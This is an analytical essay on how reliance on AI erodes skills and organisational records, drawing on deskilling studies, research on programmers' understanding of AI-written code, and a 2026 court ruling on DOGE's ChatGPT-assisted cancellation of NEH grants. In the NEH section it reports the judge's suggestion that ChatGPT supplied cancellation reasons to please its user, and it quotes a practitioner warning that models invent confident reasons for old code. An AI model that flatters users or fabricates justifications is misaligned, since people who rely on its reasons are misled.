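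Attentive work in this model has three parts, and the accountants described a decline in each. *Activity awareness* means knowing what steps the task involves, whether one performs or supervises them. Sue said you could trust the software even if you didn't always understand it. *Competence maintenance* means keeping up with the subject, in this case tax law. Amy often stopped listening during internal training because she thought the software would handle any changes. *Output assessment* means examining the result. The accountants began sending FAMSyst's reports to the tax office without checking them, although they were legally responsible for the contents.

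In the model, explanations can help people stay attentive, but they also encourage reliance. The accountants at AccComp felt reassured because they could look up an explanation, and so they didn't look any up. An organisation that buys a system because it provides explanations may therefore get little benefit unless somebody has a reason to read them.

The model is a plausible account of one firm, but it has had little testing. It contains no measurements, and the researchers chose the pattern because it seemed to fit. They later showed the model to four practitioners at two other accounting companies, who found it convincing. A stronger test would compare similar firms that use the same software, only some of which make their accountants do a few cases by hand each month.

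### Why neither staff nor managers noticed

FAMSyst worked very well. The tax office had often queried the accountants' reports before 2008 but did so much less afterwards, and auditors didn't complain. John, the team leader, recalled, "All was well as long as we had FAMSyst in use." But the reports were evidence of what the accountants and the software could do together, and managers had no separate evidence of what the accountants could do alone.

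The accountants also had little evidence that they were losing the skill. People usually discover that they have forgotten how to do something when they try to do it, and for seven years the accountants didn't have to try. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also compare the case with research by Sparrow and colleagues on how people remember things they can look up. People learn what information a computer holds, and this can take the place of knowing it themselves. The accountants felt that the firm still had the knowledge, and in a sense it did, but only while it kept paying for the software.

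The best-known theory in this area is Arnold and Sutton's *theory of technology dominance* (1998), which concerns systems that help professionals such as auditors make decisions. It holds that people come to rely on such a system when the task is complex, they know the system well, and it suits the way they think about the problem. Arnold and Sutton also predict that knowledge in a profession's field will grow more slowly if the profession uses these systems widely for a long time. If they are right, a profession could eventually run short of people who know enough to improve the systems.

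Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite several studies of auditors that support the theory. Some found that long-term users knew fewer of the relevant facts and rules, and another found them less able to carry out the procedures. But Sayed's study of business software found no deskilling, and Orellana's found that employees made up for knowing less about the task by knowing more about the system. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that skill erosion can stay hidden for as long as the system works. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to disprove while the system is still in use.

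### How the accountants recovered

AccComp's accountants could still open old client files in an offline version of FAMSyst. They extracted spreadsheets and tried to work out how the program had calculated its figures, which was enough to solve some of the simpler cases. They also read the manual and the tax regulations, asked colleagues in other departments for help, and discussed example cases in workshops. This time, managers made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write their own manuals.

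By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. Mary said the process had become clearer and she no longer had to look everything up. Carol also changed the team leader's role, so that staff were now supposed to work out answers within the team and go to the leader only if they got stuck. AccComp kept automating the more repetitive steps, but its managers were now aware of the risk.

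The accountants had several advantages that the foundation would lack. FAMSyst followed fixed rules, so a careful person could work backwards from its figures. The tax law set out what the figures had to comply with, and the vendor's consultants knew how the program worked. If the foundation's members tried to reconstruct the theatre's assessment, they would have no law that states how good a theatre's budget has to be. The assistant might also give them different reasons each time they asked, or its developer might have replaced the model.

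### Doctors who used AI on some days and not on others

Measurements from medicine are better because researchers can count what doctors find with and without AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

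In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. It was on some days and off on others as part of a separate trial. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations from the three months before the system arrived with examinations from AI-free days in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

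Each of these doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most.

Other things had changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The number rose mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the study couldn't adjust for. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest drops, and unusually high rates tend to fall back towards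 the average anyway.

Even with the AI system switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that other trials may have overstated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already been weakened by using AI. But a change in the patients or the workload could also explain a drop on days with and without AI. After adjustment, the difference between the original rate and the rate with AI could have been due to chance.

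Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that such experienced people could lose it in three months and suggests their habits had changed. In a letter to the journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this *skill reallocation*. A doctor who expects the system to spot growths may spend less effort looking for them and more on exposing every part of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless as long as hospitals make sure doctors can still manage without AI, for instance by scheduling regular practice with it switched off. In their reply to these and other critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for proper trials.

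A newer study from Norway found no lasting loss. For *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers had taken it away. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

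| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

The study was too small to rule out a modest loss, especially among the less experienced doctors, three of whom performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. But the estimates for the experienced group are hard to reconcile with a lasting loss as large as the drop in Poland. Their odds of finding a growth were 0.93 times what they had been (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 in Poland. This comparison is rough because the two studies counted different things. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a study by Okumura and colleagues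 in which doctors' detection rates without AI held up over three years, although the doctors may have been improving with experience over that time.

Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so the effect may fade once the AI is gone. That would be quite different from AccComp, where the accountants took about two years to relearn their task. The doctors had also kept practising, because they still steered the camera and examined the bowel when the system was on. At AccComp, FAMSyst did almost the whole task for seven years. This suggests that it matters how much of a task people still do themselves, though the evidence comes from very different kinds of work.

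### People who learn a task with AI

New employees may never develop the skills that experienced staff can lose. They increasingly learn their jobs with AI from the start, as Amy did with FAMSyst, and experiments suggest that this can leave them less able to work without it.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems, some with access to GPT-5, which already had the answers. After about a dozen problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning and set three more. In the first experiment, people who had had access to the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who hadn't. But part of this gap may have come from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded anyone who got fewer than three of the earlier problems right, and weak participants with the AI could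 avoid exclusion by copying its answers.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested people's ability beforehand and analysed results from 585 of them. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but was still statistically significant. People who had been given AI also skipped more problems in the first experiment, but in the second this difference could have been due to chance.

How people used the AI seemed to matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The few who had the AI but said they didn't use it solved 89%. These groups had done about equally well at the start. Still, people chose how to use the AI, and everyone received the same pay whether or not they got the answers right, so those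 who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task.

A 15-minute session can't show that people lose skills they already have. A simpler explanation is that the people without AI got more practice. That alone is a concern in an office where junior staff learn by doing routine work. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students did worse on their own after practising maths with GPT-4. A version that worked more like a tutor reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it.

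Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Participants asked more often when asking cost less, and those who put more effort into reasoning for themselves improved more. People who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and worse than their results with AI would have predicted. A manager who sees only an employee's AI-assisted reports could easily overestimate how well the employee reasons without AI.

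Neither Liu and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues asked anyone to reconstruct a decision. Their participants worked on fractions and logic puzzles, which have right answers that a person can work out from the question alone. To reconstruct a decision, a grants officer also has to know a good deal about the other applicants. She would probably need far more practice than these participants did, but it is unclear how much of that practice she would miss by using AI.

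### Whether it matters if the skill is obsolete

People have always given up skills that machines made unnecessary, mostly with good reason. Few drivers of automatic cars need to change gear by hand, and keeping up an old skill takes time that could be spent learning a new one. AccComp's accountants liked FAMSyst and asked for something similar in the new system. Their manager told the researchers that automation was the best option because profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin.

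Rinta-Kahila and colleagues agree that organisations have to let obsolete skills go to benefit from technology, but they see erosion as a problem when workers remain accountable for a task they no longer understand well enough. AccComp's accountants were in this position. They were legally responsible for their clients' tax reports, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues note that misconduct can lead to extra tax for the company or, in extreme cases, prison for the accountant. By contrast, drivers who can't change gear by hand don't have to explain an automatic gearbox's choice of gear to anyone.

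An organisation could also make somebody else answerable, such as the software's vendor. AccComp did something like this when it hired the vendor's consultants to correct its reports. This approach can work for tax calculations, where the vendor may know the rules better than the client. But it makes the organisation more dependent on the vendor, which may refuse to explain its rules, as the German bank's supplier did. It would hardly work for a grant decision, because no software company can tell the theatre why the foundation's trustees care more about local benefit than about a tidy budget.

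People also need skill to recognise which skills are obsolete. One accountant recalled that while AccComp was preparing for the new system, people talked about a "luxury feature" that the firm decided to leave out. About a year later, the accountants found out that this feature allocated the differences between the accounts and the tax records.

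## Why the record no longer shows how a decision was reached

Even someone skilled at reconstructing decisions needs material to work from. Office work used to produce much of it as a by-product. When a member of the foundation's committee wanted to refuse an application, she had to persuade four colleagues, so she circulated a draft, one objected in the margin, and another answered by email. The exchange left versions of the draft that a later reader could compare, and several people who had heard the argument.

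When a member works through the question with a chatbot, the exchange stays in her own account, and her colleagues see only the paragraph she brings to the meeting. If an AI tool then writes the minutes, they will probably be longer and clearer than "Not funded: budget unconvincing", but they still won't explain how she arrived at that paragraph. The foundation's old files were often poor too, but people who disagree tend to leave traces of the disagreement, and a polished summary written afterwards can easily omit them.

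### What a saved chat can show

The foundation could ask its staff to save their chats. It would then have the member's question, the files she attached and the chatbot's reply, a fuller record than it had of conversations in the corridor. The log could also show that the chatbot spotted the budget problem, if she now believes that she spotted it herself.

The log would not show what persuaded her to refuse the theatre's application. Suppose the AI's reply listed six weaknesses, with the budget fourth. She may have checked all six against the application, or stopped at the budget because it matched a doubt she already had. She may even have decided to refuse before she asked the AI, then picked the weakness that was easiest to defend.

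Some logs contain very little of the user's own thinking. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small browser game, half of them using an AI agent that edited the code directly. The students using the agent copied requirements from the assignment in about 79% of their prompts, so anyone who read the chats later would mostly find text from the assignment.

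A record of approvals can be just as uninformative. In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*, van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls (2026) report on a discussion among 22 software practitioners and academics. They use the term *fly-by approval* when an AI agent asks for confirmation so often that people agree out of habit, as they do with cookie banners. The log then shows that a named person approved every step, although she may not have thought about any of them. This is the researchers' interpretation of the discussion, and they did not measure how often it happens.

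Many organisations lack even these logs. Missing records caused problems for both public bodies whose 2025 decisions later came before a court and a parliament.

### Programs that outlive their makers' understanding

Software is a good test of how much a record can preserve, because programmers keep unusually complete records. Their tools store every change with its author, date and usually a comment, and the whole team can read the program itself. If thorough records were enough to explain past decisions, programmers should be able to explain theirs easily.

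The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued long before AI wrote any code that such records leave out the most important part. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he says that a programmer's main product is a *theory* of the program, and that the code and documents are secondary. He takes the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person who has a theory can do something and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program know what each part corresponds to in the world and why it is built as it is. When someone asks for a new feature, they can see how it resembles what the program already does, and so where it belongs.

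Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group received annotated code and design notes that discussed the compiler's structure at length, as well as personal advice from the first group. Even so, in several major cases it proposed additions that would have bypassed that structure and destroyed the compiler's simplicity. The first group saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the design.

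Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without any such advice. About ten years on, one of the original authors learned that the old structure was still visible, but that additions had made that structure useless.

Naur concludes that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if computers go on running it. He calls it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory from documentation alone. His evidence doesn't support so absolute a claim, because it consists of a few cases that he knew himself or heard about from people involved, and the second group did finish its compiler. He also accepts that a new team can build a theory of an old program with some effort, but warns that it may differ from the original.

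This warning applies to any organisation that tries to explain an old decision from its files. Suppose the foundation receives its first application from a project that runs entirely online. A member who remembers why the founders cared about local benefit can say whether the project qualifies. A newcomer who has only the guidance can also work out a sensible answer, but may base it on a purpose the founders never had.

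### Cognitive debt

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) applies Naur's idea to programming with AI. Margaret-Anne Storey, a software researcher, had taught a course in which student teams built software over a semester. By about the eighth week, one team could hardly make a simple change without breaking something else. The students blamed *technical debt*, the later cost of shortcuts and messy code. When Storey talked to them, she found that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together, and they hadn't written the reasons down.

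Storey told LeadDev, a publication for software managers, that on one team only one student had supervised the AI that generated the code. The others relied on that student to understand the code, but when someone requested a change, the student admitted they couldn't make it.

Storey calls the erosion of a team's shared understanding *cognitive debt*, and the lack of written goals, constraints and reasons *intent debt*. Each makes the other harder to repair, because a team that has forgotten its reasons has to look them up, and a team that never wrote them down has to ask its members. Storey's students could do neither. She adds that a team can clean up messy code later, but reasons nobody recorded at the time of the decision are hard and sometimes impossible to recover.

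The students' case is an anecdote, and Storey doesn't compare them with teams that worked without AI. Student projects fell apart before chatbots existed, and she acknowledges that programmers have always copied code they didn't fully understand. She thinks AI has changed how fast that gap in understanding grows and made it harder to notice. An article by the consultancy Thoughtworks gives the story some extra authority by describing the students simply as "a development team".

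Programmers describe similar problems. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich et al., 2026) reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners. One writer points out that when a senior engineer leaves, some of what they knew remains in colleagues' memories, notes and old messages, whereas the context of an AI coding session is lost when the session ends. Another describes how code review has changed from a conversation between developers into a check on generated code. A third says the code remains after the justification for it is lost.

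Saved sessions would preserve some of that context. The review can't show how common these problems are. Tavantzis and colleagues searched for writing about them, and a team that uses AI and understands its code well has little reason to write about a loss of understanding. The researchers also deliberately did not count how often each problem came up.

### Whether programmers understand code that AI wrote

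Several experiments in 2026 measured the loss directly. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 students, academics and professional developers each wrote one short piece of code themselves and another with a chatbot. For a third task, they only read the description. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked participants to find them.

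| | Written alone | Written with a chatbot | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

Participants understood code they had written with a chatbot less well than code they had written alone, but much better than a stranger's. Memory seems to account for part of the difference. They said they had found 59% of the errors in the code they wrote alone because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the chatbot-assisted code.

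Using the chatbot was arguably worthwhile in this experiment, since participants spent ten minutes less on average writing code and only half a minute more looking for errors. But the tasks were tiny, and participants took the test in the same session. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot's code and copied the task description into their prompts also did worse.

Screen recordings of participants checking their code did not reveal the gap. Oertel and colleagues found no obvious difference between the two conditions. Participants ran the program and the tests about equally often in both, and all submitted code had to pass the researchers' tests. One participant described checking the generated code as "tests pass, zap, done." A manager with these recordings could confirm that someone had tested the code but could not tell whether anyone understood it.

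Balepur and colleagues found a larger gap with an agent that does more of the work. Students in their comparison group had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the game themselves. Afterwards, all the students answered questions about their own code, including what particular parts were for. The agent users built better games in less time but scored much lower on the questions. Those who reviewed the agent's changes file by file got 78% right and those who accepted changes automatically got 62%, though each of these groups had only six or seven students. Even the file-by-file reviewers scored below the average for students who wrote their own code.

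Then all the students had to add features without the agent. The agent users did slightly better, apparently because they started with better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

Other results are less clear. In a study by Alakmeh and colleagues, cited by Oertel and colleagues, 21 people showed no major difference in comprehension with and without AI overall, although participants who let the AI lead had trouble explaining their work. Most of these tests also cover only how code works. Someone could answer every question correctly and still not know why the team chose one design over another, which is what Storey's students couldn't explain.

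It would be particularly useful to test this at companies that develop AI, since their own models now write most of their code. Anthropic's 2025 survey of its engineers used self-reports and usage data, so it can't show whether an engineer could explain, a few months later, why code Claude wrote is the way it is.

### When AI-written documents become sources

Documents written by AI can become sources for later ones. Suppose an assistant summarises the refusal of the youth theatre as "budget unconvincing". The next year, the theatre applies again, and the assistant searches the foundation's files and describes an applicant with "previous weaknesses in financial planning". In the third year, the assistant finds both documents. A committee member could easily think the second confirms the first, although it is only a rewording.

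Matthias Holweg of Oxford and Thomas Davenport of Babson College make a broader version of this argument in a June 2026 article for Harvard Business Review. As The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* (2026) explains, they use *knowledge decay* to mean a feedback loop in which poor AI-generated work degrades the information companies use to make decisions. The work looks polished, so colleagues may not notice that it is wrong or empty. In a passage quoted in OODA Loop's *Your AI strategy may be training employees to stop thinking*, they argue that when this happens "at scale and in sequence", the processes themselves start to deteriorate and people eventually stop trusting them.

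Researchers have measured parts of this loop. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. This figure includes anyone who has done so even once, and doesn't measure how often they do it or how much of the output was wrong. The Next Web also puts the cost of rework at $9 million a year. That estimate covers what companies spend on fixing bad documents, so it leaves out knowledge decay, which concerns the ones nobody fixes.

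Old documents can also influence new answers, as the past refund decisions did in Yao and colleagues' experiment. But the researchers attached those decisions themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often an office assistant would retrieve a misleading one.

In software, AI already helps write the records of decisions that it later uses. Participants in van Heesch and colleagues' discussion described drafting records of design decisions as one of the most common and least controversial uses of AI. The same records now serve as a memory for AI agents, which otherwise retain no record of what they did in earlier sessions. One participant's team keeps a short document of basic rules that only humans may edit, because both the staff and the AI have to follow it.

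That companies end up knowing less as a result has been argued but not shown. Errors may disappear if staff correct them, and AI may also fix mistakes that people made. To test the claim, researchers would have to follow a company's documents through several rounds of rewriting and compare each version with an independent account of the facts.

### Forgetting what nobody knew

Management researchers had a theory of how organisations lose knowledge well before generative AI. Martin de Holan and Phillips (2004), in *Remembrance of Things Past?*, developed a typology of organisational forgetting from an exploratory case study of strategic alliances. A version for managers, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, adds two deliberate kinds of forgetting to memory decay and failure to capture:

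| | Established knowledge | New knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Lost by accident** | Memory decay | Failure to capture |
| **Discarded on purpose** | Unlearning | Avoiding bad habits |

Discarding knowledge can be good for an organisation, and the German bank did so deliberately when it stopped relying on its consultants' impressions of customers. But an organisation that discards some knowledge on purpose can also lose other knowledge by accident. If the foundation deletes staff chats after a month to protect applicants' privacy, it may also lose the only trace of why it refused them.

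When reasons stay in a private chat, the organisation has failed to capture them. The loss is closer to memory decay once the summary turns into a "previous weakness", even though every document survives. *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context* (Broekema, 2025) counts the gradual loss of a lesson's origin and meaning as forgetting. The foundation's third-year committee would know that the theatre has a reputation for weak budgets, but not that the reputation began with one chatbot reply.

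Broekema also borrows the medical distinction between two kinds of amnesia. An organisation with retrograde amnesia can't recall old lessons but can still learn new ones, while one with anterograde amnesia remembers the past but can't retain anything new. An organisation that can explain the decisions it made before adopting AI, but not those it has made since, would resemble the second. This is only an analogy, from a conceptual article that reports no new data.

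The theory fits less well when the member never understood the reason. Broekema defines forgetting as the loss of knowledge that an organisation had acquired. If the member passed on the chatbot's criticism without looking at the budget, the foundation never knew whether the budget was weak, so by this definition it did not forget anything. The usual precautions against forgetting, such as interviewing people before they leave, would not help, because she could only repeat the criticism.

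### Whether AI could keep a better record

AI can also record and retrieve far more than people wrote down. Software can transcribe a whole meeting that a minute-taker would have reduced to four words. The civil servant in Malmö who found a ten-year-old report by accident might have found it in seconds with a good AI search. Storey (2026) suggests in a blog post that deliberate use of AI may make people's thinking more visible. One of van Heesch and colleagues' participants called documentation a "tedious job". Many teams used to leave no record at all, and an AI draft that the decision-maker corrects the same day may well be better than that.

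This argument is strong for reasons that somebody expressed, but weaker for reasons that nobody expressed or worked out. A full transcript of the foundation's meeting would show a member saying that the budget looks unconvincing, followed by a vote. It would be more accurate than the minutes, but a reader still couldn't tell from it why the same fault didn't count against two other projects.

An AI asked to fill such gaps afterwards may invent the reasons. A practitioner quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues warns that a model asked about old code may "invent a confident-sounding reason", which is worse than replying that the reason is unknown. Storey is also wary of AI-generated documentation. A team with a complete set of explanations looks as if it understands its system, so nobody notices if it doesn't.

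AI explanations also don't automatically give people the understanding they lack. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code got 64% of the questions right, about the same as those who had copied the assignment into their prompts. Six people are too few to show that explanations don't work, and students who were already lost may have been more likely to ask. According to *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), no study has yet traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom, so it is unclear how much a decision record would help if AI drafted it and the decision-maker only approved the wording.

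## What happens when a court or parliament asks for the reasons

Two public bodies have had to account in unusual detail for decisions they made in 2025. In the United States, a federal court examined how officials cancelled more than 1,400 grants for work in the humanities. In Britain, a police inspectorate and a committee of MPs looked into why supporters of an Israeli football club could not attend a match in Birmingham. In both cases, staff had used an AI chatbot, and the head of the organisation did not know at the time.

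Both decisions were investigated because they were highly controversial politically, which makes them poor examples of ordinary office work. But the investigators obtained emails, spreadsheets and recordings from the days when people were deciding, and could compare them with what the same people said months later.

### How the endowment chose its grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency, funds work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. In her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), Judge Colleen McMahon describes how the agency usually awards grants. Panels of experts assess an application and staff make a recommendation. A council of the agency's chair and 26 private citizens reviews it, and the chair decides. Adam Wolfson, a senior official, testified that chairs follow the council more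 than 90% of the time. He could recall only "a couple" of cancelled grants in about two decades at the agency, and in the examples he gave, the recipient had broken the terms of the grant.

Congress wrote some of the criteria into law. The agency may support work that reflects the diversity of American culture, including the culture of minority and tribal communities, and its chair must give particular regard to scholars and institutions from under-represented groups.

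On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff reviewed every grant since January 2021, when President Biden took office, and rated its connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable, but they didn't cancel any. On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had set up to cut spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or with grants before that year. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

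### One question about 1,162 grants

Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated not applicable. He pasted the short description of each one into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation. There were 1,162 descriptions, according to a list of court exhibits published by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), one of the organisations that sued.

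Fox didn't define DEI for ChatGPT, and he testified that he was unsure how it understood the term. The words "at all" made a vague criterion even broader. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, because the project would celebrate the architecture and culture of the period, and for an edition of ancient Roman laws, because this "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It classed discussions about Chinese American war veterans as DEI, but not a reading programme for veterans and other people in West Texas.

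The format left little room for reasoning. If a model has to start with yes or no, it gives its answer before writing any explanation, unless it works through the question separately first. ChatGPT also sometimes exceeded the length limit. Its explanation of why a history of plastics in American cities counted as DEI ran to nearly 180 characters but didn't connect the two.

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have guessed that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to please him. Models tend to agree with their users, but the question didn't reveal which answer Fox preferred, and ChatGPT sometimes answered no. A simpler explanation is that the question was broad. Someone could test this by running the same descriptions again with a definition of DEI.

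Fox copied the answers into spreadsheets under the heading "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff ratings. According to ACLS, he marked every grant that staff had flagged as involving DEI, which removed the distinction between high and low ratings. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that DOGE marked as DEI and cancelled, but this total appears to cover the combined list, not just the grants that ChatGPT flagged.

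### What the officials said under oath

Lawyers questioned Fox and Cavanaugh in January 2026. Cavanaugh said they had looked at each grant's description, its size and whether any money remained to be paid. They had not opened the applications or anything the agency's staff had written when reviewing them.

Fox could give a criterion of sorts. When the lawyers asked why a documentary about a massacre of Black Americans counted as DEI, he replied that it was "focused on a singular race". When they asked how he had determined what a minority was, he said, "Inherently focused on any ethnicity, culture, gender." Taken literally, this would also cover the German theologian and the Italian composer whose grants survived, so the criterion used was evidently narrower than the one he stated.

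The cancellation letters went out in the name of Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, who knew less than Fox did. Nobody had told him that ChatGPT wrote the rationales, and he testified that he didn't consider AI an appropriate tool for the purpose. When he was shown some of the rationales, he agreed that they made no sense. One described a plan to digitise old books with movable flaps as "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts".

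On 1 April 2025, McDonald emailed Fox to ask him to spare any grant whose rationale showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. McDonald nevertheless testified that he had been "the final decider". He could not explain why an encyclopedia of Virginia had kept its grant when other projects that mentioned inclusiveness had lost theirs. McMahon concluded that someone who can't explain such choices did not make them. That doesn't quite follow, because people forget their reasons. ACLS also says that McDonald and Wolfson produced one list of grants to keep. The emails are better evidence that DOGE was in charge.

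The letters gave yet another set of reasons. One version said the recipient's grant no longer served the agency's priorities and "materially fails to comply" with its terms, but nobody had checked whether any recipient had complied. Like the German bank's customer with no debts, a scholar who proved that she had met every condition would have disproved a reason that nobody had used to make the decision.

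### What the government had on file

When the grant recipients sued, the government produced 27 documents as the record of the decision. None identified the criteria or who had applied them, and none mentioned ChatGPT. In December 2025, McMahon ruled that this could not be the whole record. The government then handed over about 3,700 more documents.

The use of ChatGPT was one of the best-documented parts of the process. Fox's spreadsheet contained the question, the description and ChatGPT's answer for each grant, but it couldn't show whether Fox had thought about any particular answer.

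The conversations between the officials are harder to recover. Fox and his colleagues also used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. Fox testified that his messages to several of them had all been deleted this way (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Video-Recorded Deposition of Justin Fox*, 2026). He had not searched his personal phone for evidence because he was sure it held nothing about the NEH. Fox and Cavanaugh testified that they had done the substantive work by email or on government phones and had used Signal mainly for logistics and brief updates. ACLS and two other scholarly associations asked the court to penalise the government for the missing messages. McMahon criticised the officials' record-keeping but refused the request, because the associations had won without the messages and had not shown that anyone meant to keep evidence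 from them.

Some of the surviving messages are misleading. On 31 March 2025, Fox emailed McDonald, "We're getting pressure from the top on this". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had not applied any such pressure and that the message was a tactic to hurry McDonald along. Someone who had only the email would probably conclude that the White House had intervened.

### The attempt to blame ChatGPT

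According to McMahon, the government suggested that ChatGPT, not the government itself, was responsible for any classification of grants by viewpoint. In the milder passage she quotes from its brief, the government argues that Fox used ChatGPT only to bring out the context of a grant and to "inform DEI rationale". She rejected both versions of the argument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not name any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. She held that when officials adopt an AI system's classifications in an official action, those classifications are the government's own under the Constitution.

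On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled for the grant recipients on three grounds. DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the agency's grants. The cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because they penalised views associated with DEI and a perceived association with the Biden administration. They also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to cancel.

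She declared the cancellations "without legal effect", the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge ruled DOGE grant cuts violated First and Fifth Amendments* reports, and permanently barred the government from enforcing them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. The Authors Guild (2026), also a plaintiff, announced that the court had ordered every grant reinstated. But McMahon notes that recipients who want an order for payment might have to go to a different court.

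None of the three grounds depends on the use of AI. If Fox had read all the applications himself and used the same criteria, the cancellations would have been just as unlawful. McMahon did not decide the claim most relevant to reasons, that the government had acted arbitrarily by cancelling grants en masse without considering each one. It was unclear whether her court could hear that claim, and the recipients had already won on the others. Her ruling therefore settles who is responsible for an AI system's classifications, but not how good the reasons for a cancellation have to be.

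ChatGPT's answers helped the recipients win. McMahon found that in hundreds of cases the rationale showed ChatGPT had picked out a grant solely because it involved a particular race, sex or other protected trait. Its stated reason for picking one grant was that the project concerned "a Black community". An official who wanted to cancel the same grant might have written "no longer a priority" and left no such evidence.

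### Whether the grants would have survived without ChatGPT

ChatGPT may have made little difference to which grants survived. On the day he first met the agency's leaders, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a spreadsheet called "Biden Grants". It listed 1,295 awards with about $322 million unspent, which he presumed the government could claw back. McDonald understood the aim to be a "clean slate". DOGE eventually listed about 1,477 grants to cancel and spared about 40 from the Biden years, so it cancelled roughly 97%. Several hundred of the cancelled grants had no DEI label.

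A grant that ChatGPT judged unrelated to DEI therefore had little protection. A judgment that it was related mattered in principle, since Cavanaugh testified that such a grant could not stay on the list to keep, but that list was so short that most grants would probably have missed it anyway. The best argument that ChatGPT mattered more than this is that the rationales made the operation easier to carry out. Without them, McDonald might have resisted harder, or DOGE might have needed more time than it was willing to spend.

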